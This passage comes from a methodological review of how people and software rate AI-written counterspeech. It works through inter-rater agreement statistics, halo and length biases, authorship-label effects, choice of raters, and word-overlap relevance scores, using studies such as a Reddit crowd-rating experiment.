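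For ordered answers, the distance between two answers is the number of ratings that lie between them, plus half the ratings at each end. Study 1 has two 2s, one 3, four 4s and three 5s. The distance from 3 to 4 is therefore 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the distance from 4 to 5 is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Squaring these distances and averaging over the five replies gives

Dₒ = (0 + 2.5² + 0 + 3.5² + 0) / 5 = 3.7

The ten ratings form 45 pairs, whose squared distances add up to 750, so Dₑ is about 16.7 and alpha is 1 − 3.7/16.7 ≈ 0.78. In study 2, Dₒ is 10 and Dₑ is about 8.9, so alpha is about −0.13, which means Anna and Ben agree slightly less than they would by chance.

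The result depends on the distance used. In an example with four observers and 12 items, Krippendorff gets 0.743 if all mismatches count equally, 0.815 with the ordinal distance and 0.849 if the steps between answers count as equal. A single item can also change the result in a table this small. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, reanalyses the same data and finds that dropping one item, which the observers rated 1, 2, 3 and 4, raises the first figure from 0.74 to 0.86.

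Cohen's kappa, for two raters, also corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers that match, and pₑ is the share that would match if each rater gave each answer as often as they actually did, but without regard to the replies. In study 1, pₑ is 0.28 and kappa is 0.44. In study 2, pₑ is 0.68 and kappa is −0.25. The basic version of kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 1 and 5.

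### What merging scale points does to kappa

Researchers can soften this by merging scores before they calculate kappa. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) did so in *ParsCN*, for a collection of 1,100 Persian hate speech examples with replies by people and language models. Two experts rated some of the replies from 1 to 5 in half points, and the researchers merged the nine possible scores into low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). Kappa then ranged from 0.655 for fluency to 0.770 for tone, with effectiveness at 0.692 and relevance at 0.724.

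If we merge Anna and Ben's answers in the same way, they agree on four out of five replies in study 1, and kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.58 even though neither has changed a rating. In study 2, every answer becomes "high", so kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

The Persian ratings are uncomfortably close to study 2, because nearly all the averages are about 4 or higher. Suppose two raters each call 95 of 100 replies "high" and five "medium". If they agree on three of the medium replies, kappa is 0.58. If they agree on four, it is 0.79, so a difference of one reply can make the agreement look strong instead of moderate. This may explain why fluency, normally an easy quality to judge, had the lowest kappa and the highest averages.

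Merging scores can also hide a consistent difference between raters. Tone had the highest kappa, yet the first expert's average was 0.16 to 0.36 points higher than the second's for all six sources of replies (people, four language models and translations from an older collection). A 4.5 and a 5 both count as "high", so this difference does not lower kappa. On relevance, the first expert gave human-written replies the lowest average and the second gave them the highest. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity report that human-written replies came first, which is true of the combined averages but depends on the second expert's scores. The kappas suggest that the experts could tell a poor reply from a good one. They are much weaker evidence about which source is best, because the sources differ by only a few tenths of a point.

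### Near-zero agreement in the Reddit experiment

The crowd workers in the Reddit experiment agreed far less. Cima and colleagues report three measures: alpha, the share of pairs of workers who gave the same answer, and the normalised match distance. For two single answers on a five-point scale, this distance is the gap between them divided by 4, the largest possible gap.

| Criterion | Alpha | Same answer | Normalised match distance |
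|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.004 | 30.4% | 0.263 |
| Adequacy | 0.005 | 30.1% | 0.267 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 | 30.5% | 0.259 |
| Persuasiveness (author) | 0.002 | 28.6% | 0.278 |
| Persuasiveness (conversation) | 0.003 | 29.0% | 0.275 |
| Artificiality | 0.002 | 28.5% | 0.281 |
| Contextualization | 0.008 | 28.5% | 0.282 |

Cima and colleagues call the agreement between pairs moderate and the distance low, and explain that most answers fell in the middle and upper part of the scale. That explanation accounts for practically all of the agreement. If workers used the five answers equally often and at random, two of them would match 20% of the time. Now suppose they still ignore the replies, but 4% of answers are 1, 9% are 2, 22% are 3, 42% are 4 and 23% are 5. The chance of a match is

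0.04² + 0.09² + 0.22² + 0.42² + 0.23² ≈ 0.287

and the average gap is 1.11 points, a normalised distance of 0.278. These are almost exactly the figures for persuading the author. The percentages are invented, but they show that workers could produce the reported agreement without reading a single reply.

### Two assistants and three criteria

The two graduate assistants who judged 150 replies for Hong and colleagues gave yes/no answers, so their raw agreement also needs to be corrected for chance. The share of "yes" in their final answers gives a rough estimate of how often they would agree by chance.

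| Criterion | Initial agreement | Expected by chance | Approximate kappa | Replies they had to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92% | 65% | 0.77 | 12 |
| Suitability | 78% | 56% | 0.49 | 33 |
| Effectiveness | 64% | 57% | 0.16 | 54 |

This order makes sense because a reader can check relevance against the post, while suitability also depends on taste and local customs, and effectiveness has to be predicted. Alpha was also lower in the Reddit experiment for the two persuasiveness statements than for relevance and adequacy, although differences of 0.001 or 0.002 may only reflect rounding and chance.

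The assistants settled every disagreement by discussion, so the published results give one answer per reply and don't show the 54 disagreements about effectiveness. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also let the more confident person win. A third assistant might well have led the group to different answers.

### How systems can differ when raters don't agree

The Reddit experiment found statistically significant differences between configurations, which seems impossible if workers barely agreed. To see how both can be true, it helps to read alpha as a share of variance. Hughes shows that for a simple model in which each rating is a reply's true average plus random error, alpha with squared differences is the intraclass correlation:

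α = variance between replies / (variance between replies + error variance)

The ratings in the invented answer pattern above have a total variance of 1.09. An alpha of 0.004 means that 0.4% of this variance is between replies. The replies' true averages, meaning those that an unlimited number of similar workers would give, therefore have a standard deviation of only about 0.07 points.

Small differences can still be detectable. Each worker rated two replies from every configuration, so subtracting the score for one configuration from the score for another removes that worker's general leniency. If the differences have a standard deviation of about 1 point, their average over 2,444 workers has a standard error of

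1 / √2,444 ≈ 0.02 points

Suppose the three configurations without fine-tuning all score 0.13 points higher than the four fine-tuned ones, and replies within a configuration are equally good. That gap alone would produce an alpha of 0.004. It is also more than six standard errors wide, so a significance test would detect it easily. The significant result would show that the crowd rates one group higher on average, but not that any two workers would agree.

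The two groups of workers rated the same 140 replies, one group with context and the other without, so comparing their ratings gives a partial check on the ranking of configurations. Cima and colleagues combined all the criteria into one ranking per group and found a Kendall correlation of 0.62 between the two rankings. Seven configurations form 21 pairs, and 0.62 means that both groups put 17 of them in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 3.5% of the time. The main division, between configurations with and without fine-tuning, therefore looks dependable for these replies, but the order within each set is less certain.

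### The reliability of a reply's average

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much more reliable a reply's average is than a single rating. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested how averaging affects agreement on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity about 20 years earlier. Researchers who use the set rely only on the average of its 13 ratings per pair. Wong and Paritosh repeated the study twice on Mechanical Turk and compared the two repeats. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from 0.574.

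In the Reddit experiment's group without context, each reply received about 244 ratings on each statement. For relevance, with an alpha of 0.004,

R = (244 × 0.004) / (1 + 243 × 0.004) = 0.976 / 1.972 ≈ 0.49

so about half the variation in the replies' average scores is real and half is noise.

| Criterion | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average of 244 | Ratings per reply needed for 0.8 |
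|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.005 | 0.55 | about 800 |
| Relevance, truthfulness | 0.004 | 0.49 | about 1,000 |
| Persuasiveness (conversation) | 0.003 | 0.42 | about 1,300 |
| Persuasiveness (author) | 0.002 | 0.33 | about 2,000 |

The published alphas are rounded to three decimal places, so an alpha of 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025. The reliability of the average score for persuading the author is therefore between about 0.27 and 0.38.

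Scores with a reliability of 0.5 are a poor basis for choosing between two replies. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the higher-scoring reply is the one this crowd actually considers better in 75% of pairs. With a reliability of 0.33, the figure is 69%, even after nearly 500 people have given an opinion on the pair.

The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, as if drawn at random from one population, that their errors are independent, and that researchers combine the ratings by taking the mean. It also requires an intraclass correlation, so using alpha in its place depends on the link that Hughes describes, and is an approximation when alpha is calculated with an ordinal distance. Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, so a preference for polite wording that raters share would remain in the mean.

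Noisy averages also weaken findings about single replies. Cima and colleagues found that features of a moderator's style predicted adequacy across configurations but hardly at all among replies from the same configuration. Style may have had little influence on workers. But if most of the real variation lies between configurations, the averages within one configuration are mainly noise, and no feature of the text could predict them well. Noise could also explain why they found no significant differences in persuasiveness between replies to identity attacks, insults and other kinds of toxicity.

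Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of a single rating, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the average, which describes the data researchers use. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs for "good" agreement should apply to averages, which researchers can make more reliable by buying more ratings.

### Why the workers agreed so little

Vague criteria probably contributed to the low agreement between workers. They had only one sentence explaining each criterion, and "suitable as counterspeech" can reasonably be read in several ways. But alpha was just as low for relevance to the post, on which the two assistants agreed in 92% of cases.

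**Similar replies** lower alpha even if raters are careful, because there is less real variation for them to detect. The selection method had removed unusual replies, but the 140 that remained still ranged from long, polite requests by an apparent moderator to one-line remarks with no request, and careful readers would probably have noticed these differences.

**Differences in how workers use the scale** also lower alpha, since one worker's 3 may be another's 4. If this were the main cause of the low alpha, workers would still tend to rank replies in the same order. Cima and colleagues report an average rank correlation between workers of 0.002 to 0.005, as close to zero as alpha, which gives no sign of a shared order. This is a crude check, because pairs of workers had on average only 1.4 replies in common.

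**Careless answers** could easily produce such figures. Two workers agree beyond chance only if both are paying attention. If a share q of workers are careful and the rest answer without regard to the reply, alpha is roughly q² times what it would be among careful workers alone, provided that both kinds spread their answers equally widely. With an alpha of 0.25 among careful workers, and one worker in eight careful, the result is

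0.25 × (1/8)² ≈ 0.004

Nobody knows the real share of inattentive raters. The example shows that agreement falls quickly as that share grows, but that the average rating can still lean in the right direction when many raters are inattentive.

Ratings from Mechanical Turk may be especially unreliable. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk*, workers who had passed strict qualification filters still failed to tell machine-written stories from human ones. The Reddit experiment's checks on speed and attention would catch the most obviously careless raters, but not someone who varies their scores and reads only the control questions.

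Automated answers have since made such filters much less useful. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A researcher collecting ratings in late 2026 can't assume that a coherent answer comes from a person.

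Yet language models are a doubtful explanation for low agreement. If many workers had pasted the same reply into similar chatbots, their scores would probably have been similar. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate hateful comments, and the models agreed well on most questions, with an alpha of 0.758 on whether a comment called for violence. Scripts that click at random, or an agent told to play a different character each time, would fit the Reddit figures better.

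The remaining explanation is that workers read carefully but held different views. This is plausible for persuasiveness and, to some extent, for adequacy. It is less plausible for relevance, because people have much less reason to disagree about whether a reply concerns the post above it. The alpha of 0.004 for relevance suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem. The workers who checked politicians' statements for Roitero and colleagues had a hard task, but they had to look for evidence first, and they agreed more, though still very little. Agreement was also easier because those statements ranged from true to absurd.

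### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement between raters as error. One reader may find a blunt retort brave while another finds it childish, and on this view neither is wrong. Forcing raters to agree, or averaging their answers, therefore discards information about how the public would receive the reply. Cima and colleagues lean toward this view. They suggest that low reliability may reflect people's different expectations and backgrounds, and that it strengthens the case for tailoring replies to their audience.

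Genuine differences between raters and random clicking can produce the same alpha. The table breaks down the variance of ratings in each of two hypothetical crowds.

| Source of variation | Crowd with strong tastes | Crowd with no stable tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between replies that everyone perceives | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Each worker's general leniency | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Each worker's taste for particular replies | 50% | 0% |
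| Noise | 20% | 70% |
| **Alpha** | **0.004** | **0.004** |
| **Correlation between a worker's first and second ratings, leniency removed** | **0.72** | **0.01** |

The crowds differ only in the last row, and measuring it requires a repeat test, in which the same people rate the same replies twice. Someone who gives a retort a 5 this week and again next week, while others give it a 2, has a stable opinion. If the 5 becomes a 2, that person probably had no opinion to study. The Reddit experiment had no repeat test, so its low alphas are not evidence for or against the idea that audiences need different replies.

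Researchers could run an inexpensive repeat test to check whether differences between raters are stable. They could invite a few hundred workers back after a week and mix some of the old replies with new ones, so that people rate from judgement rather than memory. Stable ratings would still need interpreting, because a worker could be consistent simply by always preferring longer texts. But if the differences are stable, it is worth asking who likes which replies, and a single average may no longer be the right summary.

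### Separating strict raters from weak replies

Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, treat a rater's strictness as something to estimate and remove. They share this aim with the mixed models that account for lenient and strict workers. The version that Sachdeva and Boudol use for hate speech compares each answer k with the one just below it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − s − τₖ

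For counterspeech, θ would be the quality of the reply, δ the difficulty of the statement (how good a reply must be before people agree with the statement), s the severity of the rater, and τₖ the difficulty of the step from answer k − 1 to answer k.

If a reply has θ = 1, a statement has δ = 0 and the step from 3 to 4 has τ = 0, the right-hand side is 2 for a lenient rater with s = −1, who has an 88% chance of choosing 4 rather than 3. For a strict rater with s = 2, it is −1 and the chance is 27%. Because the reply is the same, the model attributes the whole difference to the raters. It can separate strictness from quality only if the ratings are connected, so that strict and lenient people rate some of the same replies or receive them at random. If one strict person rates all the replies from one system, no model can separate the person's strictness from the system's quality.

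Researchers can also use these models to check the scale itself. In a working scale the steps rise in order, so it takes more to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neutral" to "agree". Researchers used this approach to build the *Measuring Hate Speech* collection, which has 50,070 comments, 11,143 human raters and ten questions. They found that some answers did not work as intended and merged them, for example reducing the five answers on genocide to two. The Persian study merged answers by fixed cut-offs, whereas these researchers used the ratings to identify which answers raters could not distinguish. The language models agreed closely on violence even though their steps were badly out of order, so raters can agree closely while using a scale in a way its designers did not intend.

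A Rasch model would probably not make the Reddit ratings reliable. If leniency accounts for 30% of the variance, removing it raises alpha from 0.004 to about 0.006 and the reliability of a reply's average from 0.49 to about 0.58. The basic model also assumes that raters differ only in strictness, so it would not fit a pair of raters if one prefers retorts and the other prefers polite reprimands. Rasch researchers would treat the poor fit as information about the raters or the statement instead of adding terms until the model fits. Extra terms can still be useful for diagnosis, and Sachdeva and Boudol add some to find out which questions a given rater treats unusually strictly.

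### Repeating whole studies

The most direct evidence that ratings are stable is a second study with new raters. The two repeats of WordSim-353 went well, but the task was short and clear, and the original instructions were available. In text generation, researchers often cannot attempt a repeat. The ReproHum project set out to have several laboratories rerun earlier human evaluations. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and colleagues report that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to reproduce and had enough information available. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made a repeat questionable.

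The Reddit experiment would be easier to repeat, because its statements, instructions and selection rules are public. Based on its own figures, if 244 new workers from the same population rated each of the 140 replies, the old and new averages should correlate at about 0.5 for relevance and 0.33 for persuading the author, and the gap between the configurations with and without fine-tuning should reappear. A much higher correlation from more careful workers would suggest that inattention had hidden real differences between the replies.

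## What moves ratings besides the criterion

If a second group of crowd workers found the same gap between the configurations with and without fine-tuning, researchers would know that the gap is stable, but not what causes it. Workers who score a reply for relevance or persuasiveness may be responding partly to how polite it is, how long it is, who they think wrote it, or how much they like it.

### The halo effect

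The halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression influence judgements of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that officers who rated a soldier highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence and leadership. If workers rate replies in the same way, the scores on all four criteria measure how much the worker liked the reply.

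A simple model of the score that worker *i* gives reply *j* on criterion *c* is

xᵢⱼ꜀ = m꜀ + hᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼ꜀

where m꜀ is the criterion's average, hᵢⱼ is the worker's overall liking for the reply, and sᵢⱼ꜀ is the part peculiar to this criterion, including error. If h has variance H, each s has variance S, and they are all unrelated, any two criteria have a correlation of

r = H / (H + S)

If H is four times S, every pair of criteria correlates at 0.8, and the four scores have little discriminant validity.

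The simplest test is therefore to look at the correlations between criteria. *CLIN* (2026) reports correlations among six qualities that people rated in 200 short Persian literary texts. Originality, creativity and attractiveness correlated at 0.56 to 0.58, and the other reported correlations were lower. *CLIN* describes the qualities as related but not interchangeable, and warns that such correlations do not prove that the qualities are distinct constructs.

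Rating error can make two criteria look more distinct than they are. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), people rated how reliable they found a language model on five dimensions, which correlated at 0.42 to 0.72. The paper concludes that the dimensions are related but not redundant. The highest correlation was between factual accuracy and source reliability. Each of these has a positive and a negative statement, and the answers to the two statements correlated at 0.79 for accuracy and 0.71 for sources. If each score combines its two statements, the Spearman-Brown formula gives reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.83, and the correction for attenuation gives

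0.72 / √(0.88 × 0.83) ≈ 0.84

People therefore separated these two dimensions less than the figure of 0.72 suggests.

Factor analysis uses all the correlations to estimate how few underlying dimensions could have produced them. The table shows two invented sets of results. The last row uses principal component analysis, a closely related method.

| | One general impression | Two separate qualities |
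|---|---|---|
| Relevance with adequacy | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Truthfulness with persuasiveness | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Dimensions needed to account for 85% of the variation | 1 | 2 |

In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), people rated machine translations and summaries on sliders between opposite adjectives. The researchers dropped anyone who gave every pair of adjectives the same value for a sentence, because this suggested a lack of effort. Such answers would also have made a halo effect look stronger. Factor analysis then reduced the list to eight pairs and four factors for each type of text. A similar analysis of counterspeech would need several statements per criterion, since four answers, one per criterion, are too few to reveal four factors.

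### Telling a halo from real quality

Criteria can also correlate because some workers are generous on every statement, or because some replies are better in every way. Researchers can remove the first cause by subtracting each worker's average and the second by subtracting each reply's average. If the remainders still correlate, a worker who scores a reply unusually high on one criterion tends to do so on the others, as a halo effect would produce. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies this idea to language models that grade essays. It estimates the halo from what a Rasch model leaves unexplained and compares it with the halo in trained human raters' scores.

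Even this test can overstate the halo, because a worker who misunderstands a post may honestly find the reply both irrelevant and unpersuasive. Having different people rate each criterion is cleaner, since one person's liking for a reply then cannot affect two scores. Gehrmann and colleagues describe research in which separate tasks made the criteria less correlated but cost more. If the Reddit experiment had divided the workers who had no context among the six statements, each reply would have received about 41 ratings per statement instead of 244. Unless each worker rated more replies, the reliability of a reply's average relevance score would have fallen from about 0.49 to 0.14.

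Low correlations between ratings of different qualities do not prove that the ratings are valid either, because random answers also produce them. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people's ratings of several qualities of feedback for students tended to rise together, while a language model's ratings of those qualities were almost unrelated to each other. The correlations alone do not show whether people let their overall impression affect each rating (a halo effect) or the model missed real connections between the qualities.

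In the experiment by Cima and colleagues, all four fine-tuned configurations scored lower than the baseline on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and both kinds of persuasiveness. This pattern could come from a halo effect, with workers who disliked the fine-tuned replies marking them down on every statement, or from accurate ratings of replies that were worse on every criterion. Many of the fine-tuned replies were cut off, very short or copied from the post. The qualities being rated are also related, since a reply that misses the point of a post is unlikely to persuade its author. Cima and colleagues do not report the correlations between criteria that would help to separate these explanations.

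Some results suggest that workers did more than express one general impression. They rated the fine-tuned replies as more human, even though people usually regard that as a good quality. They also scored adequacy and truthfulness differently from the other criteria when they saw the context. Neither result rules out a halo effect across the five approving statements.

Stronger evidence would be two kinds of reply that each score higher on a different criterion. Hong and colleagues' two assistants rated prompted replies as more relevant but fine-tuned ones as more suitable. A difference between criteria within one kind of reply is less conclusive. In Martone and colleagues' study, replies based on fact-checking articles averaged 3.37 for challenging a claim's accuracy but only 1.96 for promoting empathy with the targeted group. One would expect this from fact-checks, but the raters might also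 have been stricter about empathy whatever they read.

### Which ratings predict preference

Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2023), in *What Makes Good Counterspeech?*, examined whether ratings of separate qualities predict which reply people like best. They showed 29 participants 60 hateful tweets, each with three machine-written replies. GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote theirs by filling in templates, while the version of ChatGPT available in May 2023 wrote freely. Participants rated each reply on four questions and then chose their favourite. They rejected all three replies in 7.3% of the 1,740 participant-tweet pairs.

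| System | Fully understood the post | Named the right target | Would comfort the targets (1–5) | Would help others empathise (1–5) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72.8% | 62.8% | 3.45 | 3.50 | 40.9% |
| GPT-3 | 76.0% | 90.7% | 3.40 | 3.43 | 35.1% |
| GPT-2 | 59.4% | 84.1% | 3.15 | 3.21 | 16.8% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that quality (the first two questions) predicts preference but perceived effectiveness (the last two) does not. In their regression, naming the right target was significant in both comparisons with GPT-2, and understanding the post was significant for ChatGPT. Neither effectiveness question was significant.

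The regression does not support this conclusion well. Its predictors are the ratings of the reply that the participant preferred, and its outcome is the system that wrote that reply, so it describes how favourite replies from ChatGPT differed from favourite replies from GPT-2, not how favourites differed from rejected replies. This explains why naming the target has a negative coefficient (−1.645) in the comparison between ChatGPT and GPT-2. ChatGPT named targets less often, so a favourite that named one was less likely to be ChatGPT's. The coefficient does not show that participants disliked having the target named.

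A model of choice would compare the three replies in front of each participant:

P(choose reply k) = exp(β·xₖ) / Σₘ exp(β·xₘ)

where xₖ contains the participant's ratings of reply *k*, β contains the weight of each quality, and the sum covers all three replies. A large weight on understanding would mean that people tend to choose whichever reply they think understood the post best. The averages in the table suggest that perceived effectiveness would matter too, because the systems have the same order on both effectiveness questions as on preference. Three systems are too few to settle the matter.

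One example also fits this reading. For a tweet about the English Defence League, a far-right group, 13 of the 29 participants preferred GPT-2's reply. More people thought GPT-3's reply showed an understanding of the post (65% compared with 55%), but that reply defended the League as the victim of hate speech. GPT-2's reply had the highest scores of the three replies for comforting the targets and helping others empathise.

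### Emotion, length and politeness

Cima and colleagues used the software EmoAtlas to find the strongest emotion in each reply. Replies dominated by anticipation or trust had the highest median scores for persuasiveness, while angry replies scored significantly lower than others. Joyful replies also scored poorly, especially for steering the conversation, perhaps because cheerfulness seems out of place in a quarrel. The strongest emotion in the toxic comment made no significant difference to the scores.

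These results come from 140 replies that differed in many ways besides anger. If most of the angry ones came from fine-tuned configurations, their scores could be low because of their form. Researchers could test the effect of anger by comparing ratings of a calm and an angry version of the same reply.

Longer replies tend to get higher ratings from the people who wrote them. In Li and colleagues' study of vaccine posts, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations higher for effectiveness, after adjusting for complexity, information density and analytical style. In *Perceiving and Countering Hate*, Ping, Hawdon and Rho (2024) asked 458 people to answer three hateful posts each. These writers also considered their longer replies more effective. They found replies that showed more empathy more effective too, and harder to write. Writers may rate a reply higher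 because of the effort it took, which an onlooker doesn't know about.

Gehrmann and colleagues report that ratings of summaries also correlate with length, and that some researchers suggest adjusting for it. For counterspeech, adjusting for length could remove real differences in quality along with the bias, since a longer reply may have room for a better reason. In the Reddit experiment, the fine-tuned replies were much shorter than the others, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of length from the effects of everything else that fine-tuning changed.

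Politeness and attention to the post can conflict. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared replies by Llama 2 models with replies by Reddit users and crowd workers. The Reddit users were less polite, but many of their replies scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for specificity (how well a reply fits the context and the post's topic). A model trained to produce calmer conversations was the most polite, but its median specificity was only 1.5. If raters reward politeness on every statement, they may prefer a polite reply that barely addresses the post. But not all raters do this, and some of Zheng and colleagues' participants complained that every reply to an extremely hateful post was too soft.

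### Replies that seem human

The fine-tuned replies in the Reddit experiment seemed more human but got lower scores, probably because they sounded like ordinary Reddit comments rather than a moderator's intervention. The result does not show that seeming human makes a reply less persuasive.

This counts against the common assumption that replies are more effective or credible when they seem human. Song and colleagues describe human likeness as a critical influence on the effectiveness of counterspeech, but they measured whether people could identify the author, not whether the replies persuaded anyone. Cima and colleagues expected perceived artificiality to reduce credibility.

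Their results also suggest that a reply "seems human" when it lacks stock phrases. Two research assistants easily recognised the output of three kinds of model, but did little better than guessing with replies from fine-tuned models. On those, they gave the same answer in 94% of cases but were right in only about 55%, so they were probably relying on the same misleading clues. They had trouble with formulaic replies written by people, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable." In the Reddit experiment, language models wrote every reply, so any worker who thought a reply came from a person was wrong.

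Measuring the effect of believing that AI wrote a text requires keeping the text the same and changing only the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They randomly attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Across all groups, support for the policy rose an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval: 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

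Ratings of persuasiveness seem more sensitive to labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment where people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. The two results are compatible if people rate a machine's argument lower but are still persuaded by it. But the experiments used different messages, and the confidence interval in the study by Gallegos and colleagues is wide enough to include a loss of nearly a third of the average effect. Their messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, and they expect a larger penalty for more personal messages, which would include many appeals to empathy.

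A label saying who wrote a text can also change its ratings. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) swapped the labels on texts by a person and an AI. On most criteria, including naturalness and fit with the genre, the text labelled "human" received more favourable judgements, whoever had written it. Judgements of clarity and novelty depended more on the text itself. For counterspeech, a label might therefore affect sincerity scores more than relevance scores, because a reader can check relevance against the post.

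### Showing raters the conversation

Workers who saw the context gave higher scores to all seven configurations on every criterion except adequacy and truthfulness. The weaker configurations gained most.

The context may have helped workers understand replies that referred to earlier messages, such as the one about Saskatchewan. This would help some of the weaker configurations, which also had more room to improve on a five-point scale. But the baseline's scores rose too, even though its prompt contained only the toxic comment, so workers cannot simply have been rewarding replies for using the context.

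The questionnaire may have contributed. Only this group rated how personalized each reply was, and Cima and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have revealed their hypothesis. People who guess a hypothesis sometimes give answers that fit it, though it is not obvious that this would leave adequacy and truthfulness ratings unaffected. Researchers could separate the explanations with four groups of workers: one given the context, one given the question, one given both, and one given neither.

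Researchers also need to decide how much context is realistic to give raters. A bystander on Reddit can read the thread but does not get a summary of the poster's past comments, so one group of workers in this experiment knew less than a typical bystander and the other knew more.

### Who the raters are

Age and persuasiveness scores had correlations of about −0.2 in the Reddit experiment, so age accounts for roughly 4% of the variation between workers. Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.13 points among older participants compared with the human label, which gives some support to the idea that older people are warier of AI. But the Reddit workers saw no labels, so acquiescence remains a possible explanation.

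Workers' politics could matter more for particular replies. The forums that the toxic comments came from included one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for progressives, and a worker may enjoy seeing the other side rebuked. Cima and colleagues asked workers which party they favoured and acknowledge that the crowd's politics may have influenced the scores, but they don't report testing for this. It would be useful to compare the scores from workers who share the post's politics with the scores from workers who oppose its politics.

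People who belong to the group under attack may also judge replies differently. Ping and colleagues found that they considered posts about race and sexual orientation more hateful than other participants did. They were also generally more satisfied with their own replies, thought them more effective and found them easier to write, except when the posts were about gender. They may have written better replies or judged them more generously. Asking other readers to rate the replies, without information about the writers, would help separate these explanations.

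There is less evidence about experienced counterspeakers. In Li and colleagues' study, experience predicted people's willingness to post their reply, which is different from judging it well. Chung and colleagues describe interviews with members of #jagärhär, an organised counterspeech group, who believed that their replies made room for other viewpoints. These members know counterspeech better than most crowd workers do, but they also have a reason to believe it works.

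### Whose judgement each criterion needs

A large general crowd is a sensible source for some criteria and a poor one for others.

| What researchers want to know | Whom to ask |
|---|---|
| Whether the reply concerns the post | Any careful reader who can see the thread |
| Whether it suits the forum | Moderators and regular members |
| Whether it supports the people under attack | Members of that group |
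| Whether it seems sincere | The kinds of people who will read it |
| Whether its facts are right | People with relevant knowledge and sources |
| Whether it persuades bystanders | Undecided readers, by measuring their attitudes |
| Whether it persuades the author | People who hold the hostile view, or preferably the authors themselves |

Few studies involve targeted people, and not all of those collect ratings. *I'll be there for you?* (Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem, 2023) reports an experiment with 362 Muslims in Germany on how Islamophobic posts, and other people's replies to them, affected participants' own intention to intervene. The results are evidence of how replies affect the targeted group, but not of which reply its members prefer.

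*Thou shalt not hate* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2018) examined how people responded to counterspeech in the comments on videos about different groups. Under videos about Jews, warnings about consequences and expressions of affiliation were relatively well received. Under videos about another group, friendly replies and expressions of affiliation were poorly received, and some commenters objected that such replies would not change the minds of people who post hate. The commenters did not necessarily belong to these groups, but the differences suggest that a single average for the public can hide disagreement.

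None of the studies described here asked people who share a hostile view to rate the replies to it. Li and colleagues screened such people out. *Alternative Speech* (2024) comes closer. In its survey, raters took the perspective of the speaker of each of 18 hateful statements and judged how far the replies would reform that speaker, but they did not necessarily hold the speaker's opinion.

A survey could recruit people who hold the opinion a reply disputes without asking them to admit to posting abuse. Researchers could ask a general sample how much they agree with a milder claim, such as that immigrants cost more than they contribute, and show those who agree one of several replies, chosen at random. Participants would rate the reply and state their opinion again, and researchers could compare both results with a general crowd's ratings of the same replies. People who privately agree with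 a claim may still react differently from someone who has just posted it and been publicly rebuked.

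## Automatic scores and language models as judges

Finding suitable raters for every criterion takes time and money, so researchers often let software score the replies. They still have to decide which criterion each automatic score is meant to measure, and check whether it does.

### Word overlap as relevance

To measure relevance automatically, Cima and colleagues calculated a ROUGE score between each reply and the toxic post. ROUGE usually compares a text with a model answer, and here the post took the model answer's place. The simplest version counts single words:

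ROUGE-1 = 2m / (p + r)

where p is the number of words in the post, r is the number in the reply, and m is the number they share. Here are the scores of two replies to the invented post "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources."

| Reply | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "So immigrants are invading and stealing our resources?" | 7 | 0.93 |
| "Migrants contribute more to public finances than they take out." | 0 | 0 |

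The first reply only repeats the accusation. The second answers it but scores zero, because "migrants" and "immigrants" are different words.

BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of words' meanings, so related words can also raise the score. When Cima and colleagues used it in place of ROUGE, the new relevance scores were largely uncorrelated with the old ones, although two measures of the same criterion should agree more closely. Repetition also still raises the score, because a repeated word matches itself perfectly.

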